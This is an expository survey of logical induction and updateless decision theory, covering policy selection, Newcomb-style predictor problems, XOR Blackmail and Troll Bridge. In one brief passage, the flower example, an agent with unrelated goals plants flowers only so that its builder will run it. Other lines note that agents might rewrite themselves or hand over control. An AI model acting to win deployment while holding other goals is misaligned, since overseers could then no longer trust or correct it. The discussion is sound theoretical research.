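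How much an inductor learns about the digits of pi depends on how far out they are. An efficient trader has time to calculate the nth digit by day n, so the inductor must eventually learn to get it right by then too. To get digits that the market can't calculate in time, Garrabrant and colleagues use the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that it picks out digits 3, 7 and 61, and then one whose position is too long a number to write out. If no efficient method predicts these digits, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles at about 10 cents while the answer is still unknown. If the price stayed at 15 cents, a trader could keep selling and would gain about 5 cents a share on average once the answers came in.

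By the same reasoning, "this digit is odd" should cost about 50 cents, which is the probability that Nesov's wager assumed.

An inductor can also assign probabilities to statements about what other programs will do. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, focuses on this use. An agent that reasons by proof can only find or fail to find a proof that its opponent will cooperate, whereas an agent with a logical inductor can give "the opponent cooperates" a probability and revise it while the search for a proof continues. The updateless rule requires probabilities of this kind that stay fixed.

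### Why yesterday's prices are not a prior

An ideal Bayesian reasoner starts with a prior P and learns by *conditioning* on evidence. After learning E, its probability for X becomes P(X and E) / P(E), so the prior already determines what it will believe after any evidence it receives. This makes updateless choice easy to define, because the agent can skip the conditioning and judge its policies by P. It can also leave out one observation while conditioning on the rest.

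A logical inductor calculates its prices on day 1,000 afresh, with more traders and more time for each, rather than conditioning its prices from day 100 on the theorems released in between. In the example of the slow program, the price of a statement rises long before the deductive process releases it, so there may be no piece of evidence that the agent could remove to undo the change.

One can still condition an inductor's prices on a statement. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that doing so every day yields another logical inductor, whose deductive process includes the extra statement. But the conditional prices for day 1,000 still draw on all the calculation done by then. If the inductor has already found that a digit is even, conditioning on "the digit is odd" means dividing by that statement's price, which is at or near zero.

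Could the agent use the price list from an early day, before the inductor had found the digit? The trouble is that early prices need not fit together. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of every statement converges, and that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. The prices on any particular day may violate them. Suppose that on day 100 the inductor prices "the digit is odd" at 5 cents and "the digit is even" at 80 cents, and the agent uses these prices to evaluate paying in Nesov's wager:

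| How the agent works out the value of paying | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| From the price of "odd" alone | 1,000 × 0.05 − 100 × 0.95 | −45 |
| From the price of "even" alone | 1,000 × 0.20 − 100 × 0.80 | +120 |
| From both prices | 1,000 × 0.05 − 100 × 0.80 | −30 |

The same day's beliefs tell the agent to pay or to refuse depending on how it phrases the question. Prices like these can't persist, because a trader could buy both shares for 85 cents and be sure of a dollar, but the criterion does not rule them out on day 100. In fact, it does not constrain the prices on day 100 at all. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one can change the prices on any finite number of days, in any way whatever, and still have a logical inductor. An agent that goes back to a particular early day therefore has no guarantee that its beliefs on that day were sensible. (Demski's policy selection, which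 stops an inductor early and chooses a policy by its prices, has to cope with this.)

It would be better to have a prior over arithmetic that was coherent from the start. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no program can compute one. They require two things of the probabilities: every theorem gets probability 1, and if two statements provably can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

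1. Take any set of probabilities that meets both requirements, and go through the statements of arithmetic one at a time.
2. For each statement, accept either the statement or its denial, always keeping the probability of everything accepted so far above zero. At least one of the two choices will do this.
3. The accepted statements form a complete and consistent theory that contains the axioms of arithmetic.
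4. If a program could compute the probabilities, a program could also produce this theory. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program can.

Mercier and colleagues show that the nearest substitute is a set of probabilities that a program can compute only in the limit. The program's estimates of each probability converge on the right number, but no one can tell at any stage how close the latest estimate is, or whether it is too high or too low. They consider this useless for finite reasoners. They do not discuss logical induction, but the limiting prices of a logical inductor are an example of such probabilities.

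Even if the agent could compute such a prior, doing so would not help with Nesov's wager. The prior would already specify the parity of every digit of pi, so the agent would have no earlier state of ignorance in which paying looked good. A prior that leaves the parity uncertain must violate one of the two requirements, and then the agent can no longer rely on the ordinary rules for calculating expected values.

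Mercier and colleagues suggest looking for something in between, such as probabilities over "impossible worlds" that contain contradictions. The agent would not have to know every theorem, but if it had learned A, and that A implies B, it would have to conclude B. The plausible worlds of logical induction are much like this, since they obey "and", "or" and "not" but can contain contradictions that nobody has found yet. However, logical induction uses these worlds to value the traders' holdings. It does not provide the coherent probabilities over them that an updateless agent would need at any finite date.

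The traders somewhat resemble a prior, but the agent cannot use them to work out how much a policy would earn if the digit were odd, because each trader is a way of betting and does not describe a way that mathematics might be. The resemblance is in how they influence the prices. Whoever builds an inductor can choose the order in which it admits traders, and those admitted early have more influence, much as hypotheses with a high prior probability have more influence on an ordinary reasoner.

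### Five or ten, with a hidden bit

Scott Garrabrant described in 2017 what this means for an agent that makes decisions with a logical inductor. His example resembles a counterfactual mugging that the agent faces every day. On day n the agent takes either 5 or 10. A bit, b, is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent knows b when it chooses, but a predictor does not learn b until much later.

The predictor is otherwise much the stronger of the two. It uses its own logical inductor, Q, and can work out exactly what the agent would do if it were told that b is 0 or that b is 1. If A is the amount the agent takes, its utility is

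U = (A + 100 · b · Q(A = 5 | b = 0)) / 1,000.

The term Q(A = 5 | b = 0) is the probability, according to the predictor, that the agent takes 5 when b is 0. Since this term is multiplied by b, the agent gets the large reward only when b is 1. Dividing by 1,000 merely keeps the utility between 0 and 1. If the predictor foresees the agent's policy correctly, the four possible policies have these values, in thousandths:

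| Policy | b = 0 | b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Always take 5 | 5 | 105 | 55 |
| Take 5 if b = 0 and 10 if b = 1 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |
| Take 10 if b = 0 and 5 if b = 1 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |

The best policy takes 5 instead of 10 when b is 0, which earns it an extra 100 when b is 1, for an average of 57.5. An agent that learns from experience instead ends up taking 10 almost every time and averages about 10. When b is 1, the extra 100 depends on what the agent would have done had b been 0. Its current action can't change that, so taking 10 brings 5 more than taking 5. When b is 0, there is no extra reward, so taking 10 again brings 5 more. Occasionally trying 5 only confirms this, because the agent earns less whether b is 0 or 1.

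The agent would do better if it did not know b. It would then have to act the same way in both cases, and it would get 55 on average on a day when it tried taking 5, compared with 10 for taking 10. The predictor is strong enough to foresee even these experiments, so the agent would learn to take 5. The agent gets 45 thousandths a day less because it knows b.

Garrabrant thinks situations like this are common. People with nothing to hide sometimes decline to answer a question so that declining won't give them away when they do have a secret. Similarly, poker players accept losses on weak hands because they can win more with strong hands if their opponents can't tell which they are holding.

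The agent's behaviour is also not reflectively consistent. Before it learns b, it can foresee that it will take 10 either way, but it would rather commit to taking 5 if b is 0. An ordinary updateless agent would go back to its prior and choose the third row of the table. An agent with a logical inductor can't do this, because it has no prior to go back to.

That conclusion may be too strong when b is random. Garrabrant represents b by a sentence that the axioms of arithmetic neither prove nor refute, so no amount of calculation reveals it. One could run the agent's inductor again with a deductive process that never releases b. The new prices would reflect everything else the agent had learned, and b would still be priced at about 50 cents. This fails if b is the parity of a digit that the agent has calculated. Even if the deductive process leaves the digit out, the traders can calculate it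 themselves, and their trades will move the price. Preventing this would require giving the traders less time, which would also take away much of what the agent knows about everything else, including how to predict the predictor. This is why the problem is harder for computations than for observations.

Garrabrant paired this obstacle with another, which concerns actions the agent never takes. In the 5-and-10 problem, the agent's utility is a tenth of the amount it takes, so it should take 10. It chooses by comparing the utility its inductor expects if it takes 5 with the utility expected if it takes 10. But suppose one trader starts with most of the market's money and bets that taking 10 would bring nothing. The agent then takes 5, and the bet is called off because it was conditional on taking 10. The trader has lost no money and can do the same the next day. If the agent is made to take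 each action at random now and then, the trader loses its bets and the agent learns to take 10. But the agent will then sometimes take disastrous actions, and it can also learn to make the worse choice. Suppose its utility is (A + 100 · P(A = 5)) / 1,000, where A is the amount it takes and P(A = 5) is the probability its own inductor gives to its taking 5. An agent that almost always takes 5 gets about 0.105. On the rare days when it takes 10 at random, P(A = 5) is still close to 1, so it gets about 0.11. It therefore switches to taking 10, P(A = 5) falls close to 0, and its utility drops to about 0.01.

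### Pi is too simple to be uncertain about

Garrabrant also described a failed attempt to supply the missing prior using *universal inductors*. A universal inductor is a logical inductor that starts without any particular axioms. It spreads its probability over infinite strings of 0s and 1s, each of which stands for a world with every statement marked true or false.

The proposed agent has two parts. One works out as many logical facts as it can. The other chooses a policy, which fixes what the agent does for each list of facts the first part might produce. For each possible policy, the agent uses the universal inductor's probabilities to calculate its expected utility across the worlds in which it chooses that policy. It adopts the policy with the highest value and applies it to the facts it has actually found. This looks very much like the updateless rule, with calculated facts in place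 of observations.

The attempt fails because a universal inductor favours strings that a short program can generate. A short program can print the digits of pi. A program that prints many digits of pi and then departs from them has to be longer, because it must also specify where the change comes. After seeing enough digits of pi, the inductor therefore assigns probability close to 1 to the correct next digits, even if nobody has told it that the string is pi or given it the axioms of arithmetic.

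A short calculation shows how little uncertainty is left. Suppose the inductor gives the complete expansion of pi some probability c above zero. Then c is the product of the probabilities it gives to each digit, given the digits before it. Infinitely many factors can have a product above zero only if they approach 1. Even if c were as small as 1 in 2^1000, at most about 7,300 digits could get a probability below 10/11. For each of the remaining digits that is even, the agent gives an odd digit a probability below 1/11, the threshold in Nesov's wager, so it would refuse to pay.

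Before the universal inductor has seen any digits, it is uncertain about them only because it does not yet know which string it is looking at. Nesov's agent, by contrast, knows that the number is pi and is uncertain about the digit because it hasn't done the calculation. The universal inductor never reaches a stage where it has recognised pi but still finds the later digits as uncertain as coin tosses.

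Garrabrant thought that universal induction models uncertainty about which theory is true, but the agent needs uncertainty about what a computation will output. He came to regard most of the earlier work on probabilities over complete theories as a distraction. One reader defended that work as a useful analogy, because asking what an all-powerful computer would answer might help researchers think about what a very slow program will output. The reader still agreed that it was time to move on.

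### Acting on old mathematical mistakes

Even if someone found a suitable prior over mathematics, it is not obvious that an agent should use it. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, a 2025 post, argues that the updateless approach takes the demand for consistency too far. A prior that does not reflect something real is just a set of mistaken beliefs. This matters less for an agent that updates, because agents with different but reasonable priors tend to agree as evidence comes in. An updateless agent keeps judging its policies by the prior, so the evidence never corrects that judgement.

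The post argues that this is worse when the prior covers mathematics, because the agent might follow a bad strategy forever just because it was once wrong about a mathematical fact. The post's author would not build a robot that worked this way. Suppose that on an early day the agent gave a probability of 0.2 to 7 × 8 being 54. Every day a predictor asks it for 100, and says that if 7 × 8 had been 54, it would instead have paid the agent 1,000 a day, but only if the agent would pay the 100 when 7 × 8 is not 54. By the early probabilities, agreeing to pay is worth 0.2 × 1,000 − 0.8 × 100 = 120 a day. The agent soon learns that 7 × 8 is 56, but it still chooses by its early probabilities, so after a thousand days it has paid 100,000.

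The objection applies only to some uses of mathematics. An updateless agent can still follow a policy of calculating first and acting on the answer, provided its early beliefs were good enough for it to see that calculating helps. It ignores the answer only where it expects, based on those beliefs, to do better by ignoring it. But the agent then relies on its early beliefs to decide when to use its later ones, and the early beliefs may be wrong about that too.

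One remedy is to start from a later, better-informed state, but the post reports that a week of conversations with updateless decision theorists produced no agreement on how far back an agent should go. The strictest view is that it should go back to before it existed, in case other agents studied its code when deciding whether to create it. It would then know only what it could work out by pure reason. Someone might defend such an agent by saying that it does well on average across all mathematically possible universes. The post argues that there is no direct reason to believe in those universes, and that an agent that cared about them would lose out in this one to agents that did not.

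The agent could more reasonably go back only to the moment it starts running, or shortly afterwards. With enough computing power, it could simply make all its commitments then. The post suggests that a limited agent can't, because it has no time to think through every commitment it might want, so it has to work out later what it would have committed to. On this view, updatelessness is partly a way of coping with limited computation. This is awkward because the theory has no good account of what a limited reasoner's prior should be.

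The post mentions that a prior could rescue the theory if it made nearly all commitments look bad until the agent had become intelligent, but nobody has constructed such a prior. The post also reports Garrabrant's view that the problem closely resembles AI alignment, with the agent's past self and present self in place of a human and a machine.

It favors an agent that begins with evidential decision theory and uses everything it currently knows to decide what policy to follow from then on. Such an agent can commit itself to cooperating with predictors it expects to meet, without having to pretend it has forgotten any mathematics. It may need to do a good deal of mathematics before it concludes that it should change itself, which would delay its commitments until it was better informed. But this delay is not guaranteed. An agent that is free to rewrite itself could start as soon as it is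 switched on, when it knows almost nothing, and it would then be bound by its early mistakes just as an updateless agent would.

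## Choosing a policy at an early stage of reasoning

An agent that has no prior over mathematics can use the early prices of a logical inductor as a substitute. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) describes a method called *policy selection*, in which the agent stops its logical inductor early and uses the prices at that point to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for much longer and applies the policy to the later prices. Policy selection gives sensible answers in several problems that seem to require logical updatelessness. How well it works depends on how early the agent stops to choose the policy.

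### One inductor, consulted on two days

The agent faces a series of decision problems, and on problem n it has time to run its inductor for n days. A function f picks out an earlier day, f(n). Demski suggests the logarithm as one possibility. With logarithms to base 2, rounded down, an agent that can run its inductor for 1,048,576 days chooses its policy on day 20. The agent then proceeds as follows:

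1. It runs the inductor to day f(n).
2. It takes each policy on a finite list and uses that day's prices to work out the expected utility of adopting it.
3. It adopts the policy with the highest value, except on rare exploration rounds, when it picks a policy at random.
4. It runs the inductor on to day n, gives the new prices to the policy, and does what the policy prescribes.

A policy here is a program that takes the day-n prices, P_n, and returns an action. If m stands for f(n), the agent adopts the policy p that maximises

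E_m( U(x) | f(x) = m, and the agent's policy on problem x is p ),

where E_m is the expected value according to the prices on day m. The formula refers to an unspecified problem x because on day 20 a statement that names problem 1,048,576 may be too long for anyone to be trading it yet. The agent therefore asks how well each policy would do on a problem whose early day is 20. With the logarithm, that covers every problem from 1,048,576 to 2,097,151. The policy can still treat these problems differently, because it sees the real n when it acts.

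The list of policies includes "take the action with the highest expected utility on day n", so the agent can still choose updatefully where the early prices favour that. It also includes the best policy for Garrabrant's problem with the hidden bit, and the agent would adopt that policy if it did not yet know the bit on day f(n).

The list must grow with n so that it eventually includes the best policy, but not too fast. Suppose the agent adds 100 policies, each worth 10, and the early prices misjudge each of them by up to 3 in either direction. The highest estimate will be close to 13, so the agent will prefer that policy to an older one that it correctly values at 12. If the list grows slowly, traders can correct this. Because the winning policy is usually overvalued, a trader can bet against all the policies near the top without knowing which of them will win. Demski did not work out how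 slowly the list must grow, but he thought it likely that some rate would work.

Exploration ensures that the agent learns what each policy leads to, which is enough to solve the plain 5-and-10 problem. The exploration here is also unusual in that others can predict it, a feature Demski explained in an earlier post, *Predictable Exploration*. An agent that explores unpredictably learns only what happens when it surprises everyone, which is little help if its rewards depend on what others predict. In policy selection, the day-f(n) inductor can't foresee the exploration rounds, but anyone who calculates for longer can. A predictor therefore foresees the trial policy and responds to it, so the agent learns what happens when others know it follows that policy.

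Demski's example of a policy worth trying comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. His NicerBot cooperates with a probability slightly higher than the probability it assigns to the other player cooperating. This gives the other player a reason to cooperate, and the small extra amount pushes a pair of NicerBots towards full cooperation. However, *Predictable Exploration* points out that a shrewd opponent might defect until the agent learned to be even more generous. Demski was unsure how two agents using policy selection would play against each other, particularly if their functions f differed.

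### Paying on a logical coin

In Nesov's wager, suppose the digit is too hard for the inductor to work out by day f(n). The inductor then assigns the two parities about equal probability, so the agent adopts the policy of paying. By day n the inductor has found that the digit is even, but the agent still follows the policy and pays.

If the inductor can work out the digit by day f(n), the agent refuses, exactly as an updateful agent would. A function f that grows more slowly makes it pay in more cases. Suppose the inductor needs 500 days to find a certain digit, and that the early prices are otherwise sensible:

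| Days the agent can run, n | Policy chosen on day √n | Does it pay? | Policy chosen on day log₂ n | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | Yes | 13 | Yes |
| 250,000 | 500 | No | 17 | Yes |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | No | 19 | Yes |

With the logarithm, the agent would pay on this digit until it could run for 2^500 days. But an agent with a million days available would choose its policies using its beliefs from day 19, when its prices might still be unreliable. Demski regards this as a real trade-off, because an agent that pays even when the coin is easy to compute must take seriously some possibilities that it would have found absurd with a little more thought.

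Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, asked in the comments whether the agent could look for muggings at the beginning and settle its response as soon as it found one. Demski replied that the inductor's first beliefs would be too poor to recognise a mugging. Armstrong also suggested that the agent commit to ignoring the coin. Demski accepted this for the mugging but doubted that all information divides neatly into facts to ignore and facts to use. A policy is more flexible because it can specify any response to a fact.

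### When the agent can compute the prediction

Policy selection also handles Agent Simulates Predictor, a variant of Newcomb's problem. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* quotes a statement of the puzzle by Gary Drescher and credits Vladimir Slepnev with a formal version. Newcomb's problem is like the two-box choice that Schwarz discusses, except that the box that may hold the million is closed. The agent may take the closed box alone or both boxes.

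In Slepnev's version, the agent has more computing power and the predictor reasons from stronger axioms. Demski's version needs only a difference in computing power, because a logical inductor with enough time learns to trust the results of stronger axioms. The predictor runs its inductor for g(n) days, where g(n) is less than n, and fills the closed box if it is at least 95% sure that the agent will take one box. The agent has time to repeat this calculation, so it can work out what is in the closed box before it chooses.

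This knowledge harms an updateful agent. Whether the agent finds the box full or empty, taking both boxes brings 1,000 more, so it always takes both. The predictor can't trace all the agent's reasoning, but a logical inductor can learn that such agents take both boxes. The predictor then leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets 1,000.

Now suppose that the agent uses policy selection, with f(n) well below g(n). On day f(n), the agent has not worked out the prediction. It does expect the prediction to be accurate, because the predictor has time to follow everything the agent does up to day f(n), including its choice of policy. The agent therefore compares the policies like this:

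| Policy | Does the predictor fill the closed box? | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Always take both boxes | No | 1,000 |
| Always take one box | Yes | 1,000,000 |
| Take one box slightly more than 95% of the time | Yes | Just under 1,000,050 |

The third policy takes advantage of the 95% cutoff. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to its confidence that the agent will take one box, an agent that does so with probability p expects 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p). This is highest when p is 1, so the agent always takes one box. In both cases, the agent later calculates that the box is full but still leaves the extra 1,000 behind, usually with the cutoff and always with the proportional amount.

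The early choice works only if the agent makes it in time. If f(n) is later than g(n), the agent already knows the contents of the box when it compares policies, and "take both" looks best again. The agent must also know enough when it chooses to see that the predictor is reliable. In the comments on *Predictable Exploration*, Demski argued that an agent that reasons by proof will probably never meet both conditions at once. By the time it could prove that the predictor makes no mistakes, it would be choosing too late for the predictor to prove what it will choose. A logical inductor can come to trust the predictor without such a proof, so Demski thought it quite likely that there is a period when both conditions hold.

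In another of Demski's examples, somebody builds an agent to plant flowers but gives it unrelated goals. The builder reads the code carefully and runs the agent only if it will predictably plant the flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting to never having existed. If it already knows that it exists, it sees no reason to plant, but if it chooses its policy before working out whether it exists, it will decide to plant. This approach fails if the inductor starts with axioms about the agent or data from the agent's senses, because the agent can tell that it exists before it chooses a policy.

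Choosing a policy early can also protect an agent from a misleading correlation. In a problem called XOR Blackmail, a blackmailer can predict both the agent's behavior and a rare disaster. The blackmailer sends a letter demanding money if either the disaster is going to happen or the agent will pay on receiving the letter, but not both. Once the letter has arrived, paying seems to guarantee that there will be no disaster. Suppose the disaster would cost 1,000,000 and has a probability of 1 in 100, and the blackmailer demands 1,000. The policy of refusing has an expected cost of 10,000. The policy of paying has an expected cost of 10,990, because the disaster is just as likely and the agent now receives and pays the letter in the other 99 cases out of 100. An agent that uses policy selection therefore refuses.

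### Who benefits from the early choice

*Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes all-upside problems from mixed-upside ones. Agent Simulates Predictor is all-upside, because the agent that gives up the extra 1,000 also gets the million. The mugging is mixed-upside, because only another possible version of the agent gains from its payment.

The distinction affects how much the decision depends on the early prices. In the mugging, an early price on the wrong side of the 1/11 threshold reverses the decision. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent compares 1,000,000 with 1,000. Its early beliefs must be good enough for it to expect an accurate prediction, but they can be wrong about much other mathematics without changing the answer. In a comment, Demski described all-upside cases as updatelessness without uncertainty. In these cases, the agent only has to recognise the better strategy, without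 weighing one possible self against another.

One reader objected that the gains go to different possible selves in both problems, since an agent that has calculated that the closed box is full could take both boxes and have 1,001,000. The reader argued that the problems still differ because the agent in the mugging exists whatever it does. An agent that sees a full box and takes both makes its own situation impossible, since the predictor would not have filled the box for it. Demski agreed, and added that an all-upside choice rules out some possible worlds in a way that is definitely an improvement, while a mixed-upside choice is a gamble.

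He thought the two kinds of problem might need separate mechanisms, one with strong guarantees for all-upside problems and the other a weaker compromise for mixed-upside ones. An earlier proposal, asymptotic decision theory, handled only all-upside problems. Policy selection treats both kinds the same way, so even an agent's decisions in all-upside problems depend on f.

Another commenter saw no point in studying agents that fail mixed-upside problems, because they are not reflectively consistent and an AI would not remain inconsistent for long. Demski didn't dispute this, but he replied that updatelessness as first conceived might be incompatible with logical induction. If so, researchers would have to achieve reflective consistency another way, or give it up and look for a substitute. Asked later what had come of the distinction, he said he still used it but that it had not yet led to much.

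### How early should the agent choose?

In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski called policy selection a compromise. Ideally, an agent's early beliefs, or prior, would already allow for everything that later calculation might reveal, so that its policy would respond well to each possible result, but he knew of no prior that did this.

An agent with poor early beliefs could avoid committing itself too soon by adopting the policy "wait until a later day and then choose". This remedy is partial, because the agent would adopt that policy only if its early beliefs correctly reflected how poor they were, and nothing guarantees that they would.

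Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked how the method differed from UDT2, an unfinished version of the updateless theory in which the agent decides how long to think before it settles on a policy. Demski answered that researchers can define policy selection precisely, which they can't do for UDT2. He also called policy selection only "mostly updateless", with f determining how updateless it is.

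Richard Ngo suggested using prices from an even earlier day, f(f(n)), to decide how the day-f(n) prices should select a policy. *Predictable Exploration* had already considered a hierarchy like this and asked which was the earliest stage one could safely put in charge. Safety is a concern because that stage can be very early. With the logarithm, an agent that can run for 1,048,576 days chooses its policy on day 20, and under Ngo's proposal it would decide on day 4 how to make that choice.

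Demski replied that it would be better to find a way to respect human intuitions about which facts an agent should be updateless about. Mistakes in either direction could be serious. An AI that is too updateless might hand over control to beings we don't think exist, while one that is too updateful might lose the chance to cooperate with distant agents that reason similarly.

Martín Soto, who had studied such hierarchies, agreed with Demski. He thought extra levels give the agent more protection against learning something harmful, but also let a very early stage make more silly decisions. He considered the general problem unsolvable, because an agent may choose before it has learned enough or after it has learned too much. It could avoid both errors only if it already knew which facts it ought to learn, and knowing that would take long thought or luck. Soto concluded that researchers should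 look at what works for human priors and the situations we face, rather than seek a general theorem.

### Troll Bridge

Some f works for each of the problems so far, even if nobody can say in advance which one. In Troll Bridge, every f that keeps growing appears to fail. Demski credits most of the ideas to Sam Eisenstat.

The agent can cross a bridge or stay put. Staying is worth 5 and crossing safely is worth 10. A troll blows up the bridge, leaving the agent with 0, if the agent is crossing only because of its exploration step. An agent that starts out believing the bridge is dangerous will cross only when it explores, and the explosions will seem to confirm its belief. Demski argued that even an agent that crosses readily at first will eventually stop, so better starting beliefs may not solve the problem.

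His argument uses Löb's theorem. According to the theorem, a consistent system of axioms such as Peano arithmetic can prove "if there is a proof of this statement, then it is true" only for statements that it can also prove outright. Anyone who uses the axioms to derive "if there is a proof of L, then L is true" therefore knows that there is a proof of L.

Let L be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets 0". The argument then goes as follows:

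1. Suppose that a proof of L has appeared by day f(n).
2. By that day's prices, crossing is worth about 0 and staying is worth 5, so the best policy is to stay.
3. If the agent crosses anyway, the reason must be exploration.
4. The troll blows up the bridge when the agent explores, so the agent gets 0.
5. Therefore, if there is a proof of L, then L is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof of L.
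7. Once this proof appears, the agent refuses to cross except when it explores.

The argument applies only when n is large enough for the early prices to reflect proofs of this kind, which the inductor can check. Choosing a slower-growing f only postpones the result. For example, if the proof appears on day 1,000, an agent that uses the logarithm keeps crossing until it can run for 2^1000 days. It then stops and gets 5 a round instead of 10, although the bridge is as safe as before.

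Demski had not checked this sketch in detail, although he was fairly sure of its conclusion. Christiano doubted it and suggested testing the proof on an inductor in which one trader starts with 90% of the money and trades to make the agent cross. Demski replied that such a trader would immediately lose its influence in a version of logical induction where a statement's price jumps to one dollar as soon as someone proves it. He agreed that the question needed a more careful check.

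*Passing Troll Bridge* (2018), by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor, took up Christiano's suggestion. It concludes that the version with jumping prices probably fails. The ordinary version may fail too. Once a proof of L exists, there is no plausible world in which a bet on L loses, so the rules that limit each trader's losses no longer restrict the size of such a bet. One trader can then bet enough to overwhelm all the others, which gives the argument its second step.

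Diffractor then limited how many shares a trader can move in a day and added an "enforcer" that starts buying shares in a safe crossing whenever their price drops below 51 cents, and will spend its whole budget to keep them above 50.5 cents. At that price the agent keeps crossing, because in this version staying is worth 0.5 and crossing safely is worth 1. The bridge usually holds, so the enforcer tends to gain money from its opponents. Even if a proof of L appeared, the agent would not act on it, so the second step fails.

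This result is incomplete, and Diffractor called the solution "horribly hacky". It assumes that news of explosions does not reach the inductor sooner than news of safe crossings. It also relies on an unproved conjecture that a gambler with the odds against it will almost never catch up with a much richer opponent. The modified market is no longer strictly a logical inductor, though Diffractor claims that all the good properties Garrabrant and colleagues proved still hold.

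Demski's later, longer account, *Troll Bridge*, includes a version in which an agent with ordinary probabilities refuses to cross even if an explosion would lower its utility by only 0.000001 and a safe crossing would raise it by 10. The agent refuses because the proof has convinced it that crossing would certainly cause an explosion. An agent that uses logical induction might cross safely for a long time before it finds the proof and stops. Demski left out the proof of this claim about logical induction, so the case against logical inductors still rests on sketches.

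Some readers thought the refusal was reasonable. In the simplest version, the agent acts only on proofs, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent's axioms are inconsistent. The agent can't prove its own axioms consistent, so its caution is understandable. Demski conceded that this agent might be reasoning sensibly but maintained that the agent that uses probabilities was not. He compared the second agent to a chess player who rejects a move because only a bad player would make it, and a bad player would go on to ruin the position. That argument is circular if the player has no other reason to think the move is bad.

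Another reader asked why the agent couldn't stop thinking before it found the proof. Demski answered that this assumes a solution to logical updatelessness, since the agent would have to know which reasoning to avoid before doing it. The proof in Troll Bridge is fairly short, so the agent would have to stop early. But it also has to think for some time before its beliefs are any good, so there may be no suitable stopping point.

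The same reader suggested that the agent could go back to its earlier beliefs after finding a harmful proof. Demski imagined a predictor that leaves the agent alone unless the agent realises that the predictor rewards one action and punishes all others. An agent that realises this and then makes itself forget is in the worst position, because it no longer knows which action to take and the predictor will still punish it for taking the wrong one.

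Löb's theorem had already caused problems in work on agents that must prove their future actions will meet some standard. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, note that these problems do not arise for agents that reason with probabilities. Troll Bridge is more worrying because such agents seem to fail it too.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski looked for a more principled solution than loosening the connection between proofs and prices. Tightening that connection normally improves an agent's beliefs, so leaving it loose for one problem seems arbitrary. He proposed that the agent keep one estimate of what it would expect on learning that it had crossed, and another of what it thinks crossing would lead to. The two should agree in real situations but could differ inside a hypothetical argument. A supposed proof that crossing is bad would change the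 first estimate without having to change the second, so the agent could still cross and the argument would fail. Demski had not yet constructed an agent that works this way, and he said that none of the proposals in the post would deal with the original puzzle, counterfactual mugging.

### Demski's verdict

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski found policy selection only partly satisfying, even where it gives the right answers, because the agent locks in its policy at the start. He expected that the chosen policy would rarely have reason to replace itself with another that runs equally fast, because it could use the inductor to predict what the other policy would do and then do the same. But he wanted an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use and still be reflectively consistent, and he doubted this method would lead to one.

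The method does offer a way to think about what would happen if the agent acted differently. An agent's designer can imagine putting various agents into the same problem and comparing the results. The agent itself can't easily do this once it knows what it will do. It can recover something close to the designer's view by going back to an early day, but each day gives a slightly different view, and Demski saw nothing that marked any of them as the correct one.

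He called policy selection "just a dirty trick which doesn't provide any insight". Someone would have to choose f so that the agent's beliefs had become sensible by day f(n) but the inductor had not yet found the crucial fact. His results cover only long-run behavior and do not say how to make that choice. He still thought the trick worth knowing, because it solved more problems at once than any other he had seen. He did not expect to find a principled way to choose f, but he expected that something formal could be said about it.

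## Judging policies by their average over many problems

Policy selection works only if somebody picks a suitable day for the agent to choose its policy. Demski's earlier paper *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* avoids this by putting each decision into a sequence of similar decisions. The agent follows the policy with the best average result over the whole sequence. It does not have to return to ignorance. It can know the digit on which a wager depends and still pay, because one digit hardly affects an average over thousands.

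Demski responds to the two obstacles that Garrabrant described in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. He sets aside the problem of untaken actions by assuming that the agent can reliably work out what it would have earned under a different policy. He then asks whether such an agent could be updateless about computations.

### Average decision theory

The agent has a finite list of policies and an accuracy margin, ε. Let V_s(n) be the average utility it would have earned over the first n problems by following policy s on all of them. When it reaches problem n, it proceeds as follows:

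1. It identifies c, the policy it followed on the previous problem.
2. It works out V_s(n − 1) for every policy s on the list.
3. If any of these averages exceeds V_c(n − 1) by more than ε, it switches to the policy with the highest average. Otherwise it stays with c.

The margin keeps the agent from switching forever between two policies whose averages repeatedly overtake each other by tiny amounts. If the averages are too hard to calculate, the agent can use a logical inductor's estimates instead, and Demski's result holds no matter how slowly the exact values become available.

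The numbering does not represent time. Each problem is a separate decision, and the agent uses the average only to choose well in each one.

Demski proves that in the long run this agent does as well as the best policy on its list, to within ε, if two conditions hold. Every policy's average must approach a limit as the sequence gets longer. The sequence must also be *tail-dependent*, meaning that two agents that act alike from some point on have the same limiting average, whatever they did before. The agent's reward on one problem may depend on its actions on others, as long as early mistakes don't change the limiting average.

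The proof is short:

1. The list is finite and every average has a limit, so after some point no average moves by more than ε/2.
2. If the agent switches after that point, it moves to the policy with the highest average. No other policy can later get more than ε ahead, so the agent never switches again.
3. From then on, the agent acts exactly as one policy on the list would. By tail-dependence, its own average approaches the same limit as that policy's.
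4. No other policy has a limit more than ε higher, because the agent would then have switched to it.

Both conditions can fail in simple cases. Suppose the agent picks red or blue on each problem. Red earns 10 if the agent's first pick was red, blue earns 1 if its first pick was blue, and any other pick earns nothing. "Always red" averages 10 and "always blue" averages 1. An agent that began with blue switches to red because of its higher average and earns nothing from then on, though it could have kept earning 1 with blue. Demski acknowledges that his agent behaves badly when an early decision has permanent effects.

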